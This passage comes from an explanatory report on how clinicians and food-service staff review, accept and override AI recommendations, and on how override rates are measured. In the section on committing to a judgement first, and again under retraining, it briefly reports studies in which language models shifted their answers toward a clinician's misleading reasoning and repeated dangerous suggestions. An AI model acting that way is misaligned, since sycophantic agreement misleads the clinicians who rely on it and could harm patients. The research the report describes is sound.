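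Clinicians may also accept recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found errors among trainee radiologists that a test of diagnosis alone would have missed. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit that estimate.

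### Experience and time pressure

Experience helped in the mammogram study. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the software, though this helps only when the software is wrong.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that doctors were usually wrong when they rejected an AI's diagnosis. The doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these cases, and it was correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33. Professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of their disagreements with it and senior trainees in 16%, but the professors' final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of the 26 cases where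 they rejected it.

These counts give a rough catch rate for the cases where doctor and software disagreed. The doctors accepted 16 wrong recommendations and correctly rejected at least 33, a catch rate of at least 67%. In the other 71 rejections, the doctor's final answer was wrong, and the software may have been right or wrong. If the software was wrong in all 71, the catch rate would be 87%. If it was right in all of them, the false override rate would be 71 out of 450, or 16%.

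Across all 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so automation bias can't explain the change. A hospital that counts every change from right to wrong as over-reliance, without checking what the software recommended, will overestimate how often doctors over-rely on it.

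Time pressure had a less clear effect. Rosbach and colleagues limited their experts to ten seconds per image for half the images. The experts made 19 harmful changes out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but 19 cases in each group are too few to rely on. The experts also followed the software more closely under the countdown, moving 54% of the way towards its estimate instead of 48%. A countdown differs from an ordinary busy day, when a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult slide and hurry through an easy one.

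### Committing to a judgement first

Many researchers ask clinicians to write down their own answer before they see the software's. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, did this with all 50 doctors in their experiment, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues in 2026 tested both orders. Doctors who used AI for a first opinion and those who used it for a second opinion both did better than doctors with conventional resources.

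In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied how often 19 veterinary radiologists agreed with AI software when reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Recording an answer first therefore seems likely to raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. By the earlier formula for the value of review, this practice makes less sense for software as accurate as the ear model than for software that is often wrong.

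Clinicians who use a chatbot have a further reason to write their own answer where the software can't read it, because the chatbot may shift its answer toward theirs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published case records. Each model first worked alone, then received a simulated clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. With an expert's notes, the proportion of answers that included at least three diagnoses from the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. With misleading notes that left out the true diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

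A doctor who tells a chatbot her theory and sees it repeated may think that she has a second opinion. She can instead ask for the chatbot's view before sharing her own, or record her own in the patient's chart and give the chatbot only the findings. If she does share a theory, saying that she is unsure of it helps. Lopez and colleagues found that signals of uncertainty restored accuracy that the models had lost to misleading notes.

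### Hard cases and real work

Clinicians can't catch an error in a case they could not have solved themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with difficult sepsis cases in which doctors working without AI chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions. If software gives such a doctor a wrong recommendation, she may doubt it but not know a better treatment. For these cases, a hospital would do better to call in a specialist than to ask the same doctor to check more carefully.

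Most experiments use written cases or saved images, and clinicians could be careless because they know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. But they also have no colleagues interrupting them and often see a much higher rate of errors than they would at work, which could make them better at catching wrong recommendations. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 user studies from medicine and other fields and found contradictory results on automation bias. They blame poor task descriptions, tests without a realistic context and too little testing with the software's intended users. They also point out that experts can often decide from the raw data. This is a good reason to expect weaker automation bias when experts do realistic tasks in their own field,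 but even the studies of experts had contradictory results. According to the nurses' pilot study, a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists fits this expectation, because they relied little on AI when classifying skin images, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

Working live also introduces errors that don't arise with saved images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-equipped ultrasound. Their recommendations on whether to take a tissue sample were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% after. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators because each gave it different images. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion about the software, but an operator who had practised only on saved images would not have learned that a poor scan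 can cause a wrong recommendation.

### What training should include

Trials often enrol only clinicians who already have AI training, and vary the software or the advice. *Trust or Verify?* used this design, as did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which enrolled 60 doctors. Such trials can't compare one training course with another, or with no course. Evidence for the separate parts of a training programme therefore comes mostly from related experiments, and some parts are supported only by guidance or common sense.

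Staff should learn the conditions under which their particular software fails. For example, dietitians who use a malnutrition score should know that retained fluid can hide weight loss. Experiments give this some indirect support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in three experiments that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI's errors on people. The participants classified invented tissue samples for invented diseases, so they had no medical knowledge to rely on. The accuracy cues in the second ChatGPT trial also helped, but they appeared during the task, so doctors could use them immediately. A warning from a course six months earlier may have less effect.

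Practice on seeded errors means giving staff realistic cases, some with deliberate mistakes, and telling them afterwards which mistakes they missed. The best direct evidence comes from outside medicine. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who met some software failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. In medicine, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. Such a pilot can show that the teaching is practical, but a hospital would need a trial to know whether it helps staff catch more errors on the ward.

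The exercises should include many correct recommendations too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians sharply losing trust in software after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was performing as expected. A dietitian who practises on 20 patients, 15 of whom have wrong scores, may go back to work and ignore the score. If only four of the 20 scores are wrong, she has to judge which ones to trust.

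Staff should also practise on the screens they use at work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to enter a correction for each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. The work was not clinical and the stakes were low, but if correcting a recommendation takes six clicks and accepting it takes one, staff may still accept wrong recommendations after training.

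Rehearsed escalation covers what staff do after they have noticed an error and someone disagrees with them. A team could act out a case like Adam Hart's, in which a nurse has to stop a fluid order and reach a doctor within ten minutes. None of the trials described here tested such rehearsals. The argument for them comes from fields such as aviation, where crews rehearse failures in simulators. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 perspective article by Ong, Merle and colleagues, draws on aviation because early automation there improved safety but also created misplaced trust. The veterinary study gives another reason to rehearse, because radiologists who had committed to an answer were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

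Sign-off requires staff to show they can judge recommendations before they work with them unsupervised. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that human reviewers of AI are not always effective or consistent, and the EU's AI Act will require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. Neither provides trial evidence that a test at the end of a course makes patients safer.

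A short test is also a poor measure of how well a clinician catches errors. If the pass mark is eight out of ten seeded errors, a clinician who catches 70% of errors in the long run will still pass 38% of the time. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 32, the same clinician would pass only 11% of the time, but such a test takes hours once it includes enough correct recommendations. The hospital could spread the cases over several weeks. The test also needs a limit on how many correct recommendations a clinician can override.

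No trial has tested retraining after a software update either, but the reason for it is strong. Lopez and colleagues checked how often language models repeated dangerous suggestions from a misguided clinician. Of the suggestions that experts thought could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. If a hospital replaced one with the other without retraining its staff, they would be watching for the wrong mistakes. Before an update goes live, the hospital could run its seeded cases through the new version and teach staff only what has changed. In a hospital kitchen, for example, it might take ten minutes to teach staff that the software now flags sesame but no longer reads allergies that nurses type as free text.

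### Whether AI weakens unaided skill

Clinicians can catch a wrong recommendation only if they can still do the work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, raised the possibility that regular use of AI erodes this ability. They studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

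Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). If lost skill explains the whole drop, about six in every 100 of these later patients had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

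The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because the two groups contained different patients and no comparison centre carried on without AI. Anything else that changed in those months could have been the cause. When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that workload might explain the drop. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower share than before AI was introduced. Since the software is meant to increase detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

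Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. Attention might return after a few days without the software, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. All 19 doctors in the colonoscopy study were experienced, so it also provides little evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the skill if they use AI from the start.

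A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI and test everyone on the same recorded examinations before and after. Until someone runs one, regular unaided practice is a precaution that takes little effort. A dietitian could assess ten patients a month before opening the software's malnutrition scores for them. If she does worse than a year earlier, the hospital can give her more unaided work before it relies on her to catch the software's mistakes.

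## How food-service staff override orders, forecasts and schedules

In the experiments on doctors, researchers knew the right diagnosis and could count how often doctors missed it. The right number of chicken portions to order for a weekend isn't known until the weekend is over, so researchers who study orders and rosters judge overrides by what happens afterwards to sales, stock or profit. Much of the evidence comes from supermarkets and other retailers because few of these researchers have worked with restaurants.

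### From forecast to suggested order

The patty example started from a need of 90 boxes without explaining the 90. In many systems, the need is forecast demand plus safety stock, a reserve in case the forecast is too low:

suggested order = forecast demand + safety stock − stock on hand − stock on order

The forecast has to cover the period until the next delivery. Suppose a restaurant orders chicken on Wednesday night, receives it on Thursday morning and gets its next delivery on Sunday morning. The chicken must last three days, so at 100 portions a day the forecast demand is 300 portions.

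Safety stock depends on how wrong the forecasts usually are. A common method multiplies the standard deviation of past forecast errors, a measure of their typical size, by a factor that reflects how often the firm is willing to run out. If the standard deviation over three days is 25 portions and the factor is 1.6, the safety stock is 40 portions, which is enough about 95% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve.

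The restaurant has 60 portions on hand, and the supplier still owes it 30:

suggested order = 300 + 40 − 60 − 30 = 250

### A tournament missing from the forecast

Now suppose a youth football tournament is coming to the park next door on Saturday. The software has no record of it. The manager expects the tournament to bring in 80 extra chicken orders, so she raises the suggested 250 to 330.

Each portion sold earns $6 after ingredient costs, and each unsold portion costs $3 because the kitchen throws it away on Saturday night. The table compares the suggestion, the manager's order and a smaller increase to 290.

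| Order | Tournament goes ahead (demand 380) | Rain cancels it (demand 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (suggested) | Sells 340, runs 40 short: $2,040 | Sells 300, wastes 40: $1,680 |
| 290 | Sells 380, wastes none: $2,280 | Sells 300, wastes 80: $1,560 |
| 330 (manager's order) | Sells 380, wastes 40: $2,160 | Sells 300, wastes 120: $1,440 |

The manager's order earns $120 more than the suggestion if she is right about the tournament, and $240 less if she is wrong. She should therefore order 330 instead of 250 only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the extra customers will come.

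An order of 290 does better than 330 in both cases, because the suggestion already included 40 spare portions and the manager added the full 80 on top. Ordering 290 is also more profitable than following the suggestion if the chance of the tournament is above one in three, but it leaves no reserve if the tournament brings 100 extra orders instead of 80. The sums leave out customers who don't come back after finding that the chicken has run out, which is one reason firms hold more safety stock than these prices alone would justify. A manager can weigh all this only if the screen shows how much safety stock the suggestion includes.

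The tournament can also distort later orders. Software that averages the last four Saturdays would combine three days of 100 portions with one of 180 and forecast 120 for the following Saturday. The manager should mark the event so that the software can leave that day out. If she had accepted the original suggestion and run out, the records would show sales of only 140 portions that Saturday, and whoever planned for next year's tournament would underestimate demand.

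### What supermarket managers changed

The best-known study of such changes, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010), examined orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations across five supermarkets in one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones.

The researchers considered two explanations. A manager's incentives might differ from the system's goal of minimising cost, or the manager might think the system's advice was poor. They found that managers' changes depended on practical details, such as how much shelf space an item had and how large a case was compared with the item's average sales. The results suggested that managers were improving on the system by allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves better stocked,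 both of which the system ignored.

When a manager changes an order to reduce handling costs, the change can reflect her own incentives as well as her knowledge. Moving a large delivery from Saturday to an earlier day makes her Saturday easier, but it also saves the company labour at its busiest time. Her interest and the company's conflict only if the earlier delivery costs more than it saves, for example because fresh food spoils sooner. A restaurant manager faces the same trade-off, with food that has a shorter shelf life, when she moves a delivery from Friday to Wednesday so that no cook has to unpack boxes during the dinner rush.

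Van Donselaar and colleagues then used the managers' changes to build a method that adjusts the system's advice automatically. This method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same average days of inventory. A company can therefore use frequent overrides in the same direction to find out what information its software lacks. Once it adds that information, managers no longer need to make the same correction every week.

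Other managers' changes look less helpful. A seminar abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes store managers who postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't recommend. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity. A May 2026 report on the American food system, covered in The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, found that grocery managers override the software to avoid empty shelves.

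Ordering more than the forecast is not always a bias. In the chicken example, a missed sale costs twice as much as a wasted portion, so a manager who isn't sure how many customers will come has some reason to order extra. But the suggested order already includes safety stock for this purpose, so a manager who adds her own reserve to every order duplicates it.

### Two experiments on limiting overrides

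Companies can run a fairer test by deciding in advance which staff or decisions will be open to override. Kesavan and Kushwaha did this in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), at a retailer of car spare parts where merchants could override software that helped decide which products to stop stocking. Overall, the overrides made those decisions significantly less profitable.

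Merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining ones. The likely reason is that predictive models do poorly when historical data is limited and are slow to reflect changing conditions, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. This would favour giving restaurant managers more freedom over a burger launched last week than over one that has sold steadily for ten years. The finding may not apply to restaurants, though, because car parts don't spoil and dropping a product is a bigger decision than trimming a day's order.

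Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a limit on how much workers could override restocking software at a large Chinese vending machine company. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first could not override the software, the second could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward changes per machine.

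Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95%, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. When workers could make only two changes, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not suffer. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with this limit chose better products to override. The limit forces workers to pick the products they are surest about instead of also acting on weak hunches.

This is the strongest evidence for any override policy outside clinical work, because the company assigned the rules at random and measured both stock and sales. But it comes from one company, and a vending machine has no cook who can substitute another dish. The benefit was largest for experienced workers and for products with growing sales, which fits the result from car parts. The researchers also simulated limits tailored to each case and estimated that these would further increase the probability of a sale, but they did not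 test them on real workers.

A restaurant chain could copy the idea by letting a manager cut two lines of each stock order without approval. Corrections to the stock figure should not count towards the limit, since a manager who had used both changes might leave a known mistake in place. Safety decisions, such as taking chicken off sale after a high temperature reading, should not count either.

### Raising a forecast and lowering it

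The vending experiment limited only downward changes, but a study of a large European retailer found more problems with upward ones. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, analysed 30 million AI forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners' large increases were common and often inaccurate, while their large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve the forecasts.

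One possible explanation is that people make large cuts for specific reasons. A hospital kitchen manager who learns that a 24-bed ward will close on Friday can take 24 lunches off the forecast with some confidence. People may more often make large increases out of optimism or fear of running out. The study cannot show whether this is correct, because the planners chose which forecasts to change, and the ones they left alone may have been easier to predict.

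These two studies also measured different things. Cutting a forecast can bring it closer to actual sales and still lose money if the product sells out. A chain should therefore decide what it wants from overrides before choosing which ones to restrict. A chain that mainly wants to reduce waste could require a reason for large increases, while one more worried about lost sales should review cuts more closely.

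Judging overrides only by forecast error can be misleading. In *Exploring the synergies in human-AI hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months. Staff soon came to rely on the AI's sales forecasts, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger when staff overrode the forecasts. On this evidence alone, the business should have discouraged overrides.

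But the forecasts also shrank over time, and sales shrank with them. Fahse and Schmitt attribute this to the software's aim of reducing forecast error and, with it, overproduction. Suppose customers want 100 rolls a day and the bakery makes 95. It sells all 95, so the forecast looks perfect. A quiet day could then pull the forecast down to 92. If the bakery makes only 92 rolls, it can't sell more than that, so the forecast is unlikely to recover. An override that adds ten rolls would look like an error on a quiet day, but it is also how the bakery would find out that customers wanted more.

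Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews. They found that bakers deliberately overruled the forecasts based on what they could see and sense on the spot, and that some of their motives had nothing to do with economic efficiency. For example, a baker might override a forecast to have a full shelf at closing time because she thinks a good bakery should have one, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the owner agrees with her.

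Staff also respond to how well the software has performed. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models, though they make fewer adjustments as the algorithm improves. A chain that introduces forecasting software too early may therefore lose its managers' trust. To avoid this, it could run the forecasts in the background for a few weeks and show managers the results before asking anyone to use them for ordering.

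### What managers know about a roster

Managers have more to add to rosters, because much of what matters in staffing isn't in the sales data. The software may count three cooks on Friday night even though one started on Monday and can't yet run the grill alone. The manager may also know that two servers work badly together, or that the students on her staff have exams next week.

Head office decisions can also disrupt a roster. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* quotes a manager who had to rework the schedule around each new worker's availability. It also cites research at the clothing retailer Gap, where one manager had four days' notice of a visit from senior staff and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the store. A forecast based on customer numbers would not have included those hours, but head office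 knew about the visit and could have entered it in the system.

Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, studied overrides of labour schedules in retail stores. The paper is also a chapter in Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), where it addresses how managers can make store labour more productive by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The paper was still a working paper in its 2026 version, so its conclusions may change, but it gives a reason not to assume that the discouraging results for stock orders also apply to staff schedules.

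However, changing a roster to match demand can make schedules less consistent, and Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation that inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. If a manager moves a cook's shift three times in a fortnight to follow the forecast, the roster will fit expected sales better. But if the cook then misses one of those shifts, the kitchen may be worse off than with the original roster.

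Managers may also override recommendations to benefit their own department. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes warehouse managers who repeatedly rejected the software's staffing recommendations, particularly when they thought too few workers would hurt their area's productivity. They also thought conditions in the warehouse changed too much for the algorithm. They may have been right, but a manager judged on her own area's productivity has reason to keep a worker whom another area needs more. Restaurant managers who share staff across branches could face the same conflict.

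Some roster problems are data problems. Modern Restaurant Management's *Many Restaurant AI Projects Will Fail. What’s Needed to Make Them Work?* points out that scheduling, sales, payroll and timekeeping systems often don't share data, and that managers quickly lose trust in unreliable output. If approved holidays are recorded only in the payroll system, the scheduling software may keep assigning shifts to someone who is away. The manager can fix each roster by hand, but connecting the two systems would make those corrections unnecessary.

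### Asking a server to stay

INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021) summarises Masoud Kamalahmadi, Qiuping Yu and Yong-Pin Zhou's study of roster changes, which analysed 1.5 million transactions from 25 restaurants in 2016. When managers asked servers during a shift to stay longer, checks for the parties those servers handled were 4.4% lower on average. Changes made with a couple of days' notice had no such effect.

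The researchers controlled for tiredness and concluded that the servers put less effort into selling extra items. The drop was larger among less skilled servers, at weekends and outside rush hours. Managers did not randomly choose whom to ask or when, so differences between shifts that the analysis missed could explain some of the drop.

Asking a server to stay longer can still make sense despite the 4.4% drop in sales. Suppose she stays and handles eight parties that would normally spend $60 each. The drop costs the restaurant about $21, but turning away even one party would have cost it $60 in sales. On a quiet evening, though, her colleagues could have served all eight parties, so the restaurant would lose the $21 and pay her extra wages without serving any more guests. Software that recommends a longer shift should therefore show the expected number of guests, so that the manager can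 reject the recommendation when the staff already there can serve them all.

The timing of a recommendation matters as much as the number of hours it recommends. If the software forecasts on Wednesday that Friday will be busy, the manager can ask for volunteers two days ahead, but if the forecast comes at eight o'clock on Friday, any change she makes is the last-minute kind that the study found costly. INFORMS reports that moving away from heavy use of such changes could raise expected profit by up to 1%. The changes in the study were mostly extensions, so managers can learn little from it about sending staff home early when the software recommends cutting hours.

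### Taking over from a drive-through voice system

Crew members have only seconds to decide whether to interrupt a drive-thru voice system, while managers have longer to consider a stock order. Taco Bell, one of the largest users of these voice systems, announced in July 2024 that it would expand them from just over 100 restaurants to hundreds (Morris, 2024, *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*). By August 2025, they were in more than 500. Customers had complained of glitches, and some felt uncomfortable with the system, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*.

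Taco Bell told the Wall Street Journal that month that it would coach its teams on when to use the software. The advice would vary by restaurant and time of day, according to Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*, which reposts parts of the interview. Sometimes the company would recommend using voice AI, and at other times it would tell crews to "actually really monitor voice AI and jump in as necessary".

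McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) concluded that, for the moment, only people could handle these orders. Taco Bell still expanded voice ordering, which was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by June 2026, according to FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. Dane Mathews, its chief digital and technology officer, said the software could ease the crew's workload and free them to engage with customers. When Taco Bell was planning the earlier expansion, he had told Restaurant Business that the company was not seeing lower labour costs.

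The statements from 2025 and 2026 are hard to reconcile on a short-staffed shift. A Taco Bell manager quoted in DDO Foods' *Voice AI in the Drive Thru* finds the system most useful when his cashiers are on break and he is covering both the front counter and the drive-through. An area coach likes it for late nights, when few people are working. But at those times nobody is free to listen for mistakes. According to the same account, usage at the pilot restaurants is about 50%, and staff sometimes step in to clarify orders.

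How often employees intervene in voice AI orders varies widely between chains. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* cites a 2025 Intouch Insight study in which mystery shoppers made 120 visits. Employees intervened in 30% of orders at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. The article is favourable to Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with 40 visits to each chain and 12, 13 and 1 interventions, so one more at Bojangles would have doubled its rate.

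Even so, the difference matters for how a restaurant assigns and trains its crew. At 40 orders an hour and a 30% intervention rate, the crew would take over an order every five minutes, so the restaurant needs someone whose job includes listening. At 3%, the crew would step in about once an hour, which is much less work but gives new employees less practice at taking over.

Coaching about times of day therefore needs to go with practice on the takeover itself. No trial has shown which exercises work best at a drive-through, but the simulator experiment in the previous section suggests including real failures. A trainer could play recorded orders, some of them wrong, while the crew member watches the order appear on the screen. She would practise stepping in when:

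- the quantity is implausible, as with the 18,000 cups of water
- the customer has to repeat an item, which may happen more often to people whose speech the software recognises poorly
- the customer asks for a person or mentions an allergy

Employees should practise continuing an order after they take over from the ordering software. If an employee starts again with "What can I get you?", a customer who has already listed six items has to repeat them all. It is quicker to read back the order on the screen, ask what is wrong and correct that item. If the customer has an allergy, the employee should check the whole order, because an item the software recorded correctly could still contain an ingredient the customer must avoid.

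## Measuring override rates and errors

Drive-through chains count how often employees override the automated system, and hospitals log how often doctors dismiss an alert. Neither measure shows whether the person was right, so two workplaces with the same override rate can have very different error rates.

### Two sites with the same rate

The table compares two invented sites. Each receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff at each site override 100. The last column shows the result if staff followed every recommendation.

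| | Site A | Site B | Follow everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| **Errors left** | **40** | **180** | **100** |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| False override rate | 2.2% | 10% | 0% |

The remaining errors are the wrong recommendations staff followed plus the correct ones they rejected. Staff at site A remove more than half of the software's errors. Site B would make fewer errors if its staff never overrode the software, because they reject correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate, like the weak reviewer in the earlier calculation. The count treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that staff who reject a wrong recommendation then do the right thing.

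Suppose head office thinks 10% is too high and tells both sites to halve their overrides, and each site gives up half of its good overrides and half of its bad ones. Errors rise from 40 to 70 at site A and fall from 180 to 140 at site B. Head office can't tell from the override rate which site the target will harm.

The override rate also changes when the software changes. If an update cuts the wrong recommendations from 100 to 10 and the staff at site A judge recommendations as accurately as before, they will override 8 wrong ones and 22 right ones. Their override rate will drop from 10% to 3%, and a manager might conclude that they had stopped checking. Ancker and colleagues had no review of which overrides were justified in their study of primary care reminders, so they could not conclude that a lower override rate would mean fewer inappropriate overrides.

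### What goes in the denominator

Doctors at the two Riyadh hospitals overrode a slightly higher share of alerts for outpatients (97.8%) than for inpatients (93.6%). But they overrode far fewer alerts per 100 medicines ordered for outpatients (38) than for inpatients (303), based on the order counts Alsaidan and colleagues report. The rate per order gives a better idea of how much work the warnings cause, because the rate per alert describes only how doctors respond to a warning.

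A single log can give three different override rates. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated MedGuard, machine-learning software that looks for medicines with no matching diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis to add. At a hospital in Taiwan in 2023, 44 doctors wrote 438,558 prescriptions, and the software flagged 10,006 of them. The researchers counted a flagged prescription as accepted if the doctor took up at least one suggestion. Doctors rejected every suggestion on 43% of the flagged prescriptions, or about 1% of all prescriptions. Some prescriptions carried several suggestions, and doctors rejected 54% of the individual suggestions.

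Some software filters alerts before anyone sees them. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* describes a filter that suppressed 1,007 of 3,516 potential alerts from implanted heart monitors, leaving 2,509 for staff. If staff had dismissed 2,000 of those, their override rate would have been 80% of the alerts shown but 57% of the alerts generated. The first figure is the right one for judging staff, because they can't dismiss an alert they never saw. The hospital needs to check the suppressed alerts separately, because the filter may have removed a real emergency.

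A similar difficulty arises when software reports no problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, that shows green when no action is necessary, yellow for advice and red when the clinician must review the case before proceeding. Counting every green light as an accepted recommendation would make the clinics' override rate look very low, even though a clinician who proceeds after a green light may never have looked at it.

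Repeated alerts inflate override counts. If a doctor has good reason to keep a patient on two interacting drugs and the alert returns every morning for nine days, the log will contain nine overrides for one decision. A better rule is to count repeated overrides as one until the dose, the drugs or a relevant test result changes, and then count the next override separately. Counting only the first override would be too simple, because if the patient's kidneys fail on day six, an override that was right on day one may now be wrong.

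Counting repeated alerts once in the analysis is safer than silencing them on the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled what happens when a hospital mutes a sepsis alert for a while after it fires. The prediction model's score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from others fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

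### Overrides that postpone or adjust

Some overrides postpone a recommendation rather than reject it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Of the 1,243 times the alert fired, users overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and chose "remind me next visit" another 182 times (14.6%). If those postponements count as overrides, the rate is 74%.

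But in 650 of the 742 overrides, the user's stated reason was to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A careful doctor might do any of these before accepting the advice. Excluding these overrides and the reminders leaves 92 overrides, or 7% of the alerts. The true share of rejections is therefore between 7% and 74%. To narrow the range, a hospital would have to find out whether the doctors who said they would repeat the measurement did so.

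The direction of a change matters too. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, software recommended how soon callers to a nurse phone line needed care, and doctors then gave their own view on 15,196 calls. They agreed with the software in 56% of calls, chose less urgent care in 34% and chose more urgent care in 10%. Based on these figures, the software seems much too cautious.

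But the software had already recommended immediate care in 11,114 of the calls, which left little room to go higher. If doctors could not raise any of those recommendations, they raised 1,517 of the other 4,082, or 37%. If they could not lower the 1,148 recommendations for home care or something similar, they lowered 5,164 of the other 14,048, also 37%. So the doctors may have been just as ready to raise a recommendation as to lower one. The raised cases deserve more attention because a caller who stays at home with a heart attack may die, while one who goes to hospital unnecessarily mostly loses time and money.

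A chain should also report increases and cuts to recommended stock orders separately, with their sizes. If a manager adds ten boxes to Monday's recommended order and takes ten off Tuesday's, her average change is zero, although she has overridden both.

### Who counts as the human

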